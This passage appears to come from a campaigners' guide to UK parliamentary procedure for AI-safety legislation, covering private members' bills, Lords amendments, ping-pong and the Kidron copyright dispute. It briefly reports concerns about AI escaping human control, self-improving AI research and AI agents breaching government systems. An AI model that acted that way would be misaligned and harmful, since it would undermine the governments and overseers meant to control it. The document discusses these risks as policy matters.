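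A promise to write is worth following up. On 8 January, Leong promised to send a letter answering the points he had missed and to place a copy in the Library, where anyone can ask to see it. The letter might be more specific than the speech because officials have time to look up the answers. A peer who doesn't receive the letter can ask about it in a written question.

The Library's briefing may have been the most useful result of Fairfax's debate. It explained how people could lose control of AI, either by trusting it too much or because it worked against them. It also set out ControlAI's call for a ban alongside proposals from better-known bodies such as RAND, the American research organisation. The Library said at the time that existing systems could not undermine human control, and that experts disagreed about whether future ones would. Viscount Camrose praised the briefing in the debate.

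Press coverage of Hunt's debate was modest. MLex, a news service for specialists in regulation, covered it in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026), and the Church Times also reported on it. The University of Glasgow (2026) announced that Stevenson had drawn on research by one of its academics. Hunt reached some more readers by turning his speech into an article for the AI summit in Delhi the following month. None of this would have put much pressure on a minister, but campaigners can still send Hunt's article to peers who missed the debate.

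New allies are harder to count. Twenty different peers spoke in the two debates, and only Foster and Clement-Jones spoke in both. The range of speakers may reflect widening interest, but it doesn't show how many allies ControlAI gained, because several speakers already supported it and others disagreed with it. Berger's question on 3 February isn't good evidence of new support either, since peers usually arrange oral questions well ahead.

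There is better evidence that one idea, a Warnock-style commission, spread. Baroness Harding proposed it on 8 January and cited the Warnock example again during Hunt's oral question on 26 January. Hunt and Tarassenko both mentioned the example in their speeches three days later, but neither government minister responded to it.

A debate has probably achieved nothing if the minister repeats an old answer, only known supporters turn up, and no peer follows up in the next month or two. Hunt's debate got almost nothing from the government, but campaigners learned which peers who had rejected a moratorium might still support compulsory testing or a commission.

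## Introducing a private member's bill

A debate gets a reply from a minister but doesn't change the law. A peer who wants to change the law can introduce a bill without asking ministers or party whips first. The bill has to pass both Houses before the parliamentary session ends, and nearly all such bills run out of time.

### How a peer's bill gets through the Lords

Any peer can introduce a bill at any time in the session, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill 2024-26* explains. The peer takes a draft to the House's clerks, who check that it is in proper form and that its title covers its contents. A campaign can write the draft, which especially helps a peer with no staff.

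The House doesn't have time for every bill that peers want to introduce, so it holds a ballot at the start of each session. The winners introduce their bills first and get places near the front of the queue for a second reading debate. The losers can still introduce their bills later, but those bills join the queue further back.

Lord Tarassenko's bill to make the AI Security Institute independent was one of those that missed out. It would have given the institute a legal role in testing advanced models before and after release and in advising Parliament as well as ministers. He was worried that a future government could close the institute or change its purpose "overnight". Parallel Parliament shows him making this case on 4 June 2026 in Lord Holmes of Richmond's debate, where another speaker complained of "two-minute soundbites". A second reading of his own bill would have given him much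 longer to speak, and a minister would have had to answer him on the details.

The Lords usually debates private members' bills on Fridays, when many peers have gone home. The House seldom votes at second reading. Normally the minister lists the government's objections but lets the bill proceed. If nobody proposes amendments, the later stages can take only minutes. A bill can therefore pass the Lords without most peers supporting it, so a campaigner who tells an MP that the Lords "backed" a bill may be overstating its support.

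### Why the Commons is harder

A bill that has passed the Lords needs an MP to take charge of it and time for debate in the Commons. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for private members' bills, and the 20 MPs who win the Commons ballot get priority on those days. A bill that arrives from the Lords halfway through the session waits behind theirs. According to Parallel Parliament, often only the ballot bills get a chance to progress.

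Debate on these Fridays stops at 2.30pm. A clerk then reads out the titles of the bills that the House has not reached, and any MP can stop a bill for the day by calling out "object". In February 2019 Sir Christopher Chope did this to a bill that helped family courts protect girls from genital mutilation. Lord Berkeley of Knighton had taken it through the Lords, and Zac Goldsmith, then an MP, was in charge of it in the Commons. The objection could have ended the bill, but ministers supported it, so they found time for it and it became law the following month.

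Ministers can also block a bill by doing nothing. A bill that needs significant public spending can't get through the Commons without a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to create an AI regulator, since paying its staff would take public money.

Peers introduce dozens of private members' bills in a typical session, but in most sessions since 2010 no more than one has become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* attributes the low success rate of private members' bills of any kind to a shortage of parliamentary time.

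The exceptions have mostly been short bills that ministers were happy to see pass. Lord Clement-Jones's Live Music Act 2012 made it easier for small venues to put on performances. Lord Hayward's Ballot Secrecy Act 2023 made it an offence to go into a polling booth with someone to influence their vote. A bill that regulates or bans the products of some of the world's richest companies is unlikely to be short, and so far ministers have not wanted one.

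### Lord Holmes's AI bill

Lord Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* got further than most private member's bills. Its text (UK Parliament, 2023) is dated 22 November 2023 and is only a few pages long.

The bill would create an AI Authority to make sure existing regulators deal with AI consistently, look for gaps between them, and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would have to follow principles including safety, transparency, fairness and people's ability to challenge a decision. It would work with regulators on "sandboxes", in which businesses can try out new products under supervision.

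The bill would require any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to have an AI officer responsible for its safe and unbiased use. Anyone training an AI system would have to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and confirm that they had consent to use it. Suppliers of AI products would have to label them clearly. The bill leaves offences and fines to later regulations.

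The Lords gave the bill a second reading on 22 March 2024, four months after its introduction. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, didn't support it, because the government thought it was too early for a general AI law. The bill still had its third reading on 10 May. Twelve days later Rishi Sunak called a general election, and the bill was lost when the Parliament ended.

The bill would probably have failed even without the election. It would have reached the Commons late in the session, with ministers against it and a new public body to pay for, and would most likely have waited there until the session ended.

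Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025, nearly eight months into the new Parliament's first session. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists no document after the first reading that day, and Parliament's separate record of the bill's papers was last updated the following afternoon. The bill appears never to have had a second reading, although the session went on for another year. Introducing a bill earlier in the session seems to help, as Clement-Jones introduced one on automated decisions by public bodies in September 2024 and got his second reading that December.

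It's less clear whether Holmes has tried a third time. Parallel Parliament's page describes the 2025 bill as still before Parliament, but a private member's bill lapses when its session ends, and that session ended in spring 2026. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, still referred readers to the 2023 text that February. When he opened the debate on 4 June, he called for an AI bill "now" but didn't mention a new bill of his own. He probably hadn't introduced one by then. He could do so on almost any sitting day, so a campaigner should check Parliament's list of current bills before writing to him about it.

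### How little the Holmes bill does about extinction

A campaigner worried about extinction would find very little in this bill to stop a company from building a dangerous system. The bill does not single out the most powerful models, so a shop that uses a chatbot would have to appoint an officer, as would a company training a frontier model. It does not give anyone the power to halt a training run or require developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

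The principles include safety and thorough testing, and an active Authority might eventually recommend something stronger. But that would take years, and ministers could ignore the recommendation. Miotti thinks only a ban would deal with the threat, so for him a law that requires labels and a compliance officer can hardly count as progress.

The bill still helped ControlAI's supporters by keeping the general subject under discussion. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who has signed ControlAI's statement, warned in Holmes's June debate that humans would lose control once AI systems could develop other AI systems by themselves. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked whether ministers would regulate AI during development and require testing before release. Both measures are much closer to the campaigners' demands than anything in Holmes's bill.

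Other speakers used the same hour to raise copyright, jobs and social media. A general AI bill attracts people with all kinds of complaints about AI, so campaigners can't expect their own concern to get the most attention.

### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI instead wrote its own bill before it had a supporter to introduce it. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped with the text, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026.

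He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. The Lords has nothing quite like it. The speeches come soon after question time on a Tuesday or Wednesday, when journalists and other MPs may still be around, but the bill then goes behind the ballot bills in the queue for debate on Fridays.

The bill, as quoted by Mondaq, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that predates the bill's introduction, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

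It isn't obvious how a court would apply this. Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States. An agent that broke into a British ministry would certainly have circumvented an authority. Lawyers could argue at length about whether it could do "serious damage" to national security, which would depend on what it found there.

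The draft therefore also covers precursors to superintelligence, including computing power, four abilities (hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology) and the automation of AI research. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are and report any suspected offence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the four abilities, for example by filtering a model's training data.

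| | Holmes bill | Sobel bill, in ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Anyone working towards superintelligence, and suppliers of computing power |
| Main requirement | Appoint an AI officer, label products, record training data | Do not build, deploy or operate superintelligence |
| Enforcement | An AI Authority and existing regulators | Ministers and the criminal courts |
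| Heaviest penalty | Left to later regulations | Life imprisonment; for companies, the greater of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover |
| International aim | None | A treaty banning superintelligence |
| Furthest stage known | Passed the Lords, May 2024 | Introduced in the Commons, September 2026 |

These precursor rules cover more than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Under the draft, a developer commits an offence by recklessly disregarding a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. A court would presume that such a risk existed if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four abilities. A company training a better programming assistant could easily make it better at hacking as well. The company could still defend itself by showing that it had considered the risk and acted reasonably.

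The ban on automating AI research could affect companies sooner. It covers work meant to let AI systems do a substantial part of that research without people approving each main stage, and breaking it carries the same penalties as building superintelligence. Companies are already moving towards this kind of automation. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the AI Security Institute as saying that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

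Supporters would make the serious argument that this is why the ban has to start early, since a law that waited for a finished superintelligence would be useless. But ControlAI tells lawmakers that it doesn't want to restrict ordinary AI, and a peer who has read the draft may ask whether any company could keep building frontier models in Britain under it. The campaigner should have an answer that doesn't depend on the bill's title.

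The draft also contains some ordinary mistakes. One clause sets a penalty for an offence under "section 13(7)", but the offence is in section 13(9), and section 13(7) is about reviewing a ministerial document. Another defines a term for use in its own subsection, when the definition was evidently meant for the previous one. ControlAI may well have corrected these before September. Such mistakes are easy to make even with an expert's help, which is a good reason to have someone else check a bill before a minister's lawyers read it.

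### The letter of September 2026

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham. According to Stan, they asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories, 15 of them former ministers, came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others.

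Several of the best-known signatories were peers, including Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service; Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. Zac Goldsmith, now Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, also signed. An objection had blocked his own bill in 2019.

The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's campaign statement, which doesn't call for one. If everyone who signed the letter also signed the statement, a little over half of ControlAI's roughly 125 supporters were willing to call explicitly for a ban. The others may have disagreed with it or missed the email.

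The government had already refused its support, and the letter did not change that. On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support the bill, though they were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact has since met part of the letter's request. The signatories can fairly say he took up the forum they wanted, the G20, but he hasn't accepted the ban they seek. The Prime Minister's Office says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

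The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that AI safety's move into national security politics matters more than whether Westminster passes the ban. Governments accept higher economic costs for security than for most other things, so companies may find it harder to resist restrictions. This is plausible, and Sobel's definition fits it well. The letter's part in this change is hard to measure because the letter came after a summer of attacks by AI agents.

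### What happened on 13 November

The Commons probably didn't debate the bill on the Friday set for its second reading. Six days later, on 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate that Davies describes as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI systems. That description could hardly be true if MPs had already debated a ban on superintelligence.

The bill was most likely too far down the day's list for MPs to reach it by 2.30pm. Someone may then have objected, or Sobel may have postponed it to another Friday. Either way, he could try again, since the session is expected to last until late 2027, but the bill would still be behind others in the queue.

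Lake's debate was on a Thursday, in time the Commons sets aside for backbenchers to debate subjects of their choice. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Campaigners who had hoped for a proper Commons debate got one within the week, without needing a bill.

### Whether a bill is worth the effort

The best reason to write a bill is that it forces a campaign to decide what it wants. It is easy to support "binding regulation" in a speech, but the drafters have to specify who must do what, which systems are covered and what happens to anyone who refuses to comply. The answers may surprise the campaign's own supporters, and it is much better to find out early that a clause would cover ordinary programming assistants.

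At second reading, peers with legal or technical experience would then point out what doesn't work in the text, and the minister would have to give reasons for opposing the bill. Holmes's bill had its second reading in 2024. Sobel's appears not to have had one yet, so the government has been able to reject it without explaining what is wrong with any particular clause.

A bill can also bring supporters together. This one gave them a specific proposal to endorse in their letter to Burnham, which newspapers covered. But ministers are free to reject a bill, and they rejected this one at once, so Sobel's claim that it "will compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep" is too strong. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* calls the bill "arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in the UK to date". That may be true, given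 how little the UK has legislated on AI safety.

The case against introducing a bill is mostly about time. ControlAI has a very small parliamentary team, which could use the hours it spends finding signatures for a bill to brief peers who have never thought about AI risk. Holmes's second attempt seems to have achieved almost nothing beyond what a short debate could have, and a short debate is what he used in the end.

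Ministers can also easily refuse a bill without having to win a vote, because it will run out of time if they wait. A bill proposing a ban is particularly convenient for this Labour government, because ministers asked about Sobel's bill can explain why they oppose a ban without mentioning their unkept manifesto promise. A bill that did only what the manifesto said would be more awkward for them, and it might also attract peers such as Tarassenko who reject a moratorium.

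A bill threatening executives with life imprisonment could also help narrower proposals, because compulsory testing looks moderate beside it. On the day they refused the ban, ministers said they were considering narrower measures, though they may have been planning those anyway.

On the evidence so far, a private member's bill on AI is worth introducing if the text already exists and the sponsor is willing, but not worth building a campaign around. A peer who tries should enter the ballot at the start of the session, keep the bill short and, before it leaves the Lords, find an MP to take it up. It also helps if each clause makes sense by itself, because a peer can then propose it as an amendment to a government bill. Tarassenko and Sobel have both used amendments too, in Sobel's case to propose an emergency shutdown power.

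## What the Lords can do to a government bill

When the Lords amend a government bill, ministers have to accept the amendment, get MPs to remove it or offer something in its place. If they let it run out of time, as they can with a private member's bill, they would lose their own bill too. The Commons can overrule the Lords in the end, but this takes time, which ministers are usually short of.

### Why ministers bargain with peers

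The government has no majority in the Lords, so it can't count on winning a vote. It also has less control over debate than in the Commons, where ministers can set deadlines for a bill and the Speaker selects which amendments MPs discuss. The Lords' rulebook, UK Parliament's *Public bills*, states that "There is no selection of amendments." The House calls each one in turn, so one backbencher can make a minister respond to an amendment that no party leader supports.

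The Conservative leader in the Lords, writing for PoliticsHome, says he rejected every proposal to limit these freedoms when he led the House for the government from 2022 to 2024, despite record numbers of defeats. (He now leads the opposition, so he benefits from his own restraint.)

Peers can badly damage a bill just by delaying it. In June 2025, MPs passed a bill to legalise assisted dying by 314 votes to 291 (The Independent, *Assisted dying law closer but MPs' support narrows in historic vote*). Peers then proposed more than 1,200 amendments (The Straits Times, *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*, 2026). They had agreed to only three when the session ended and the bill fell (England and Fox, *The assisted dying bill*, 2026).

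That was a private member's bill on which the government was neutral. Ministers can find extra days for their own bills, but each extra day delays something else they want to pass. A minister who expects a long debate followed by a defeat may prefer to concede part of what the peer is asking for.

### From a draft to a vote

Suppose a campaign wants AI developers to report serious incidents to the government, and ministers have introduced a security bill that could include this requirement. The campaign drafts an amendment and gives it to a peer. The peer takes it to the Legislation Office, where clerks advise on whether the House can consider it. The peer can table the amendment as soon as the bill has had its second reading.

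The peer may add an explanatory statement of about 50 words. It has to describe the amendment neutrally, so the campaign needs to put its arguments in a separate briefing. Up to four supporters' names can appear above the amendment (five if the minister joins them). If the names came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the crossbenches, the whips would have reason to think the clause could win votes from several parts of the House.

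Committee stage normally starts at least 14 days after second reading. Peers mostly use it for probing amendments, which are meant to make the minister explain the government's position. A peer moves the amendment, others speak, and the minister replies. The peer then usually withdraws it, because if the peer insists on a decision and loses, the rules bar the same amendment at report stage. In Grand Committee, where peers can't vote, one voice against an amendment is enough to defeat it.

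At this stage the campaign can supply a list of speakers and suggest a different point for each, because the rules discourage peers from repeating one another. It can also write questions for the minister, such as "Which existing law requires a company to report this?" That question is more useful than another warning about superintelligence because the answer may show that no such law exists.

Bargaining mostly happens between the committee and report stages. The rulebook recommends a gap of at least 14 days for a long and complex bill, which gives the peer time to meet the minister and the campaign time to rewrite the clause. A better draft may resolve an objection to the wording, but the peer will need votes if the minister objects to the whole idea.

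Ministers can offer a government amendment, a power to make rules later, a review or just a statement in the chamber. These differ greatly in value. A government amendment could require companies by law to report incidents, whereas a power to make such rules would let ministers decide whether to use it, and a review might recommend nothing. Campaigners should tell the peer beforehand which offers they think are worth accepting, though the decision is the peer's.

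At report stage the peer can call a division. Each peer can normally speak only once on an amendment, and the House expects them not to repeat at length what they said in committee. By then the campaign should spend less time on speeches and more on getting peers to vote.

Support for amendments varies widely. In three divisions on the Social Housing Bill on 20 July 2026, 38, 162 and 232 peers voted "Content", according to UK Parliament's *Find House of Lords votes*. Only the amendment with 232 votes, on shared ownership, passed. The one with 38 probably had no large party behind it. A campaign needs to ask each party's spokesperson well before the day how they will advise their colleagues to vote, and to remind individual supporters to stay until the division.

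An amendment that passes becomes part of the bill. Peers can't reopen the same question at third reading, but a minister who promised better wording can propose it then. If the minister doesn't, a peer can table an amendment to test whether the promise was sincere.

### When the Commons disagree

MPs then consider the Lords' changes, and the government can usually win the vote. In September 2025 the Commons rejected all four Lords amendments to the bill removing hereditary peers, the first by 336 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025). MPs can also replace a Lords amendment with their own wording, which is often how a compromise gets into the bill.

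The amendment's supporters in the Lords can accept the Commons' version, insist on the original text or propose an alternative. They may have to decide quickly, so a campaign can help by preparing a shorter fallback clause in advance and a note on what the Commons' version leaves out.

If both Houses insist on their positions and neither offers an alternative, the bill normally fails. It also fails if the Houses are still exchanging messages when the session ends. This gives the Lords more leverage late in a session, because ministers can't usually carry a bill over to the next session once it has left the House where it started.

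Peers seldom let a dispute go that far. In the 2022–23 session, 18 of 112 public bills reached ping-pong and took a total of 33 rounds, according to Bruno in *The Salisbury-Addison Convention*, a set of papers from the office of the crossbenchers' convenor. In 2012–13, seven of 71 bills did, taking 11 rounds. Bills that reached ping-pong averaged under two rounds in both sessions. The Lords generally make their point and then give way, though some disputes last much longer.

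Peers can win concessions before giving way. They carried motions against the government on the Employment Rights Bill on 17 November and 10 December 2025, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Lords (2025)*. Between those votes, ministers dropped their plan to protect new employees against unfair dismissal from their first day. The Conservative leader in the Lords credits his colleagues' campaign for the change. Employers had also lobbied against the plan, so peers can't claim all the credit, but the Lords' refusal to agree gave ministers a reason to settle. The bill became law that December.

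### How long the Lords can delay a bill

The Lords could once veto almost any bill. After they blocked the government's budget in 1909, the Parliament Act 1911 reduced this veto to a power of delay, and the Parliament Act 1949 shortened the delay to about a year. The limit is a month for a bill that the Commons Speaker certifies as concerned only with tax or public spending.

Under these acts, the Commons can pass most bills without the Lords' consent if the Lords have rejected them in two successive sessions. Failing to finish with a bill or insisting on amendments that the Commons refuse counts as rejecting it, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. At least a year must pass between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session and the day the Commons pass it in the second. The Lords must also receive the bill at least a month before the end of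 each session.

Together these conditions mean a delay of at least 13 months. The timetable below shows how this could work for an imaginary AI bill that ministers introduce in the Commons.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2027 | MPs approve the bill at second reading |
| April 2027 | The Commons pass the bill and send it to the Lords |
| November 2027 | The session ends without agreement, and the bill falls |
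| December 2027 | Ministers introduce the same bill in the new session |
| 13 January 2028 | A year has passed, so the Commons can pass the bill and send it to the Lords again |
| Mid-February 2028 | The bill can become law without the Lords' consent |

The real delay could be longer. England and Fox point out that if peers fail to finish the bill, it counts as rejected only at the end of the second session. In this example, that session might last until late 2028, almost two years after the bill's second reading in the first session.

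Governments have used this procedure for only seven bills since 1911, most recently to ban hunting with dogs in 2004. Three other times, they reintroduced a bill and the Lords agreed to it. Ministers rarely need to override the Lords, because peers know that ministers can do so. But the procedure doesn't apply to bills that start in the Lords, so ministers who introduce a bill there give up this threat.

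A year's delay is less useful to campaigners than it sounds. The second bill has to match the version the Commons passed in the first session, and ministers decide whether to include any Lords changes. Peers who refuse to give up an AI clause may therefore get the bill back a year later without it. They can keep the clause only if ministers would rather accept it than wait.

### Manifesto promises

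Peers also choose to follow the Salisbury convention, under which they don't reject a government bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto commitment. They also avoid "wrecking amendments", which would defeat the commitment's purpose, and return the bill to the Commons in reasonable time.

The convention dates from 1945, when Labour won a majority of 146 in the Commons but faced a Lords dominated by Conservative hereditary peers. In 2006 a committee of both Houses found that peers usually gave any government bill a second reading, whether or not it came from the manifesto.

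Peers can still amend a manifesto bill under the convention, and ministers may give up even a manifesto promise, as they did over unfair dismissal. Manifestos are also long and vague, so it's often hard to say which bills the convention covers. Meg Russell, a political scientist whom Bruno cites, thinks the manifesto matters less than the general risk of an unelected House challenging an elected one.

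If ministers introduced a bill to carry out Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful AI models, the convention would protect it from hostile peers. But the convention does not oblige ministers to introduce one. A peer who proposes a clause based on the promise can embarrass the government in debate by quoting its manifesto, though the Commons can still remove the clause.

### Amendments that cost money

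The Commons claim the final say over tax and public spending, a right called financial privilege. When they reject a Lords amendment on this ground, they give no other reason. UK Parliament explains that a second reason might suggest that MPs hadn't noticed the cost or didn't take their control of money seriously. By custom, the Lords don't insist on an amendment rejected this way, though they may propose something else.

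Parallel Parliament's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Commons rejected 12 Lords amendments to a bill on pension contributions in this way, "trusting that this Reason may be deemed sufficient". In Westminster Brief's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill*, a peer complains that ministers treated every amendment as a matter of financial privilege, leaving the Lords unable to insist on any of them.

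The Commons does not debate every Lords amendment. On an earlier national insurance bill, the Speaker found that Lords amendment 20 would impose a charge that MPs had not authorised, so it was automatically treated as rejected under Commons rules, as Parallel Parliament's *National Insurance Contributions (Secondary Class 1 Contributions) Bill Debate* records.

An amendment creating an AI regulator would be vulnerable because of the regulator's cost, as a private member's bill would be. A levy on AI companies might run into the same problem. Giving a new duty to an existing body would probably cost less, but could still cost something. The Commons regularly waive their privilege for amendments they like, so the rule is most dangerous to a clause that ministers already oppose.

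### What the defeat figures show

Government defeats are the easiest measure of what the Lords do. The counts below come from UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords*. The monthly rates are approximate because they depend on when each session began and ended. The table omits a session in autumn 2019 that lasted a few weeks and had one defeat.

| Session | Defeats | Length in months | Defeats per month |
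|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 2016–17 | 38 | 11½ | 3 |
| 2017–19 | 69 | 28 | 2 |
| 2019–21 | 114 | 16½ | 7 |
| 2021–22 | 128 | 11½ | 11 |
| 2022–23 | 125 | 17½ | 7 |
| 2023–24 | 43 | 6½ | 7 |

All of these defeats happened under Conservative governments. The coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats before them lost only 100 divisions in five years, no doubt partly because it had peers from two parties. Labour had lost one division by 11 September 2024, two months after taking office. Campaigners can check the count for the current session on the House of Lords Library's website.

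A defeat in the Lords often changes nothing in the end. The Conservative government lost repeatedly there over its bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, but the bill still became law in April 2024, according to *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* (Ridley-Castle, 2024). Russell and Maria Sciara studied defeats in the years after 1999 and found that the Lords largely got their way in roughly four in ten. That research is old and covers a Labour government with a big Commons majority, but it suggests that winning a division is still useful.

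Some defeats are also much harder to reverse than others. PoliticsHome reports that in January 2022 the government lost 14 votes in one day on its policing bill, the most since 1999. Russell explained that ministers had proposed a lot of new material, including new criminal offences, at report stage in the Lords, after the bill had been through the Commons. Peers rejected much of it. Because the rejected material never entered the bill, MPs had no Lords change to reverse, and ministers would have needed another bill to try again. MPs can, however, remove an AI clause that peers add against the government's wishes.

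The count also misses concessions that ministers make to avoid a defeat. If a minister accepts a peer's idea before report stage, the peer withdraws the amendment and the House agrees to the government's version, probably without a vote. A session with few defeats could therefore mean that peers were timid or that ministers gave way early.

Concessions are hard to count because ministers may have planned the change anyway. A campaign can compare the text of the bill before and after the peer supporting it met the minister, and ask the peer what officials said. A minister thanking the peer in the chamber for raising the issue is reasonable evidence of influence, though ministers also thank people out of politeness.

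### The objection to using unelected peers

Someone who wants AI regulated might still object to using the Lords to do it. Voters can't remove a peer who imposes a bad rule. Companies can lobby peers too, and a campaign that applauds the Lords for adding safety rules will find it hard to complain when the Lords weaken some.

The usual reply is that the Lords only ask the Commons to think again, and the procedure supports this. When peers reject the Commons' decision without proposing an alternative, the formal reason they give is always that they "wish the Commons to consider the matter again". MPs can then reject the amendment a second time, as they did with the Rwanda bill.

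The assisted dying bill is a harder case for this defence, because the Lords never sent it back. Humanists UK's *Assisted Dying Bill reintroduced into Parliament* (2026) accuses a small number of peers of having "undemocratically filibustered" it. A backbencher reintroduced the bill, and MPs rejected it by 286 to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Opponents can say the delay gave MPs time for second thoughts. But the Lords did more than ask a question, because assisted dying might now be law if they had finished their work.

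Sending the Commons an AI amendment in good time is much easier to defend than delaying an unrelated part of the bill until time runs out, especially if MPs have never voted on the issue the amendment raises. MPs have to decide on the amendment, but they can still reject it. Delaying the bill would also probably annoy the peers whose support campaigners need.

Relying on the Lords is also risky in practice, because ministers can remove an amendment in an afternoon if no MPs support it. They have more reason to offer a compromise if 40 government backbenchers have said they like it. A campaign should therefore brief MPs before the Lords vote.

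### Why the clause has to fit a bill

Peers can amend a bill to add an AI rule only if the rule is relevant to the bill's subject matter, known as its scope. If the bill has one or two purposes, the amendment must relate to them or to something closely connected. If it has three or more, the amendment can add something the bill doesn't specifically cover, as long as it broadly belongs to the same subject. The bill's clauses and schedules determine its scope, so a relevant title isn't enough.

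The Legislation Office advises on whether an amendment is in scope, and peers are expected to follow its advice. No official can forbid an amendment, so if a peer persists with one the Office considers out of scope, the Leader of the House asks members to endorse the Office's advice, and the House decides. A campaign that asks a peer to do this would have to win the procedural argument before it could make its case on AI.

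This gives ministers an advantage that lobbyists can't overcome by briefing peers, because ministers choose which bills to introduce and how broadly to write them. Peers can't use the Social Housing Bill to make AI companies test frontier models, even if every member of the House wants such a law. They would have to introduce a private member's bill or wait for a more suitable government bill.

While they wait, campaigners can read each new government bill for places where part of their programme might fit. The AI amendments that peers carried in 2025 and 2026 were all to bills that ministers had introduced for other purposes. A bill about the security of data centres could perhaps include an emergency shutdown power, but a general ban on superintelligence would probably be out of scope. The "regulation for growth Bill" that a minister mentioned in July 2026 might offer another opportunity,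 depending on its contents. Adapting to someone else's bill usually means asking for less than the campaign wants.

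## Two AI amendments that peers carried against the government

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, has twice persuaded the House of Lords to add rules for AI companies to government bills introduced for other purposes. The rules covered copyright in 2025 and chatbots in 2026. Neither set became law, but ministers made concessions each time. Those concessions are a reasonable guide to what a campaign about losing control of AI could get by the same route.

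### The copyright dispute of 2025

AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of writing, music and pictures, often without asking the owners. In early 2025 the government was consulting on a change that would let companies do this unless the owner opted out. Ministers had signalled that they preferred this approach, according to the law firm Wiggin.

Kidron wanted AI companies to disclose which copyright works they had used, so that owners could enforce their rights. The Open Data Institute quotes her slogan, "What you cannot see, you cannot enforce." She sought to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had started in the Lords and covered many other uses of data.

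Peers added her rules before the bill went to the Commons, where ministers removed them at committee stage in March 2025. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, tried to put them back and lost by 287 to 88, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. The Lords then restored them, and the bill began going back and forth between the two Houses.

| Lords vote, 2025 | What peers asked for | What the Commons did next |
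|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 272–125 | Disclosure rules within 12 months, backed by fines | Rejected it by 297 to 168, claiming financial privilege |
| 19 May, 287–118 | Disclosure rules within six months of a government report on AI and copyright | Rejected it, claiming financial privilege again |
| 2 June, 242–116 | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on disclosure | Rejected it without claiming financial privilege |
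| 4 June, 221–116 | The same amendment, on which peers now insisted | Rejected it again on 10 June, but offered changes of its own |

UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* shows that the Commons' formal reason for the first two refusals was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds". Kidron complained that this was "a very low bar". PYMNTS, a financial news site, reports that 106 Labour MPs did not vote on the first refusal, and takes this as a sign of division. Some may have stayed away in protest, but MPs miss votes for many reasons.

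The minister in the Commons, Sir Chris Bryant, also argued that the bill was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", according to Wiggin. He wanted to address the subject after the consultation, and thought that including it in this bill would delay the rest. A peer who agreed with Kidron about disclosure could still accept this argument. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records a Conservative's complaint that ministers "have relied on arguments of process" and not engaged with the substance.

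Kidron dealt with the argument about money by asking for less. Her June version no longer required ministers to write rules or pay anyone to enforce them. Westminster Brief shows that on 10 June the chair told MPs that nothing in the Lords' message engaged financial privilege. But by then Kidron was asking for a draft bill, which ministers could have published and never acted on.

### Why peers gave way on copyright

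On 4 June, peers voted to insist on an amendment for the first time in the dispute. Before the vote, the minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, warned them against "trying to collapse a Bill" that carried out several manifesto promises, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025). Her examples included help for bereaved parents seeking data about their child, and new offences on deepfaked intimate images.

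Kidron replied that the danger was "entirely, 100%, in the hands of the Commons", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), because MPs could still accept her amendment or replace it. Her position was strong because ministers can't use the Parliament Acts on a bill that started in the Lords.

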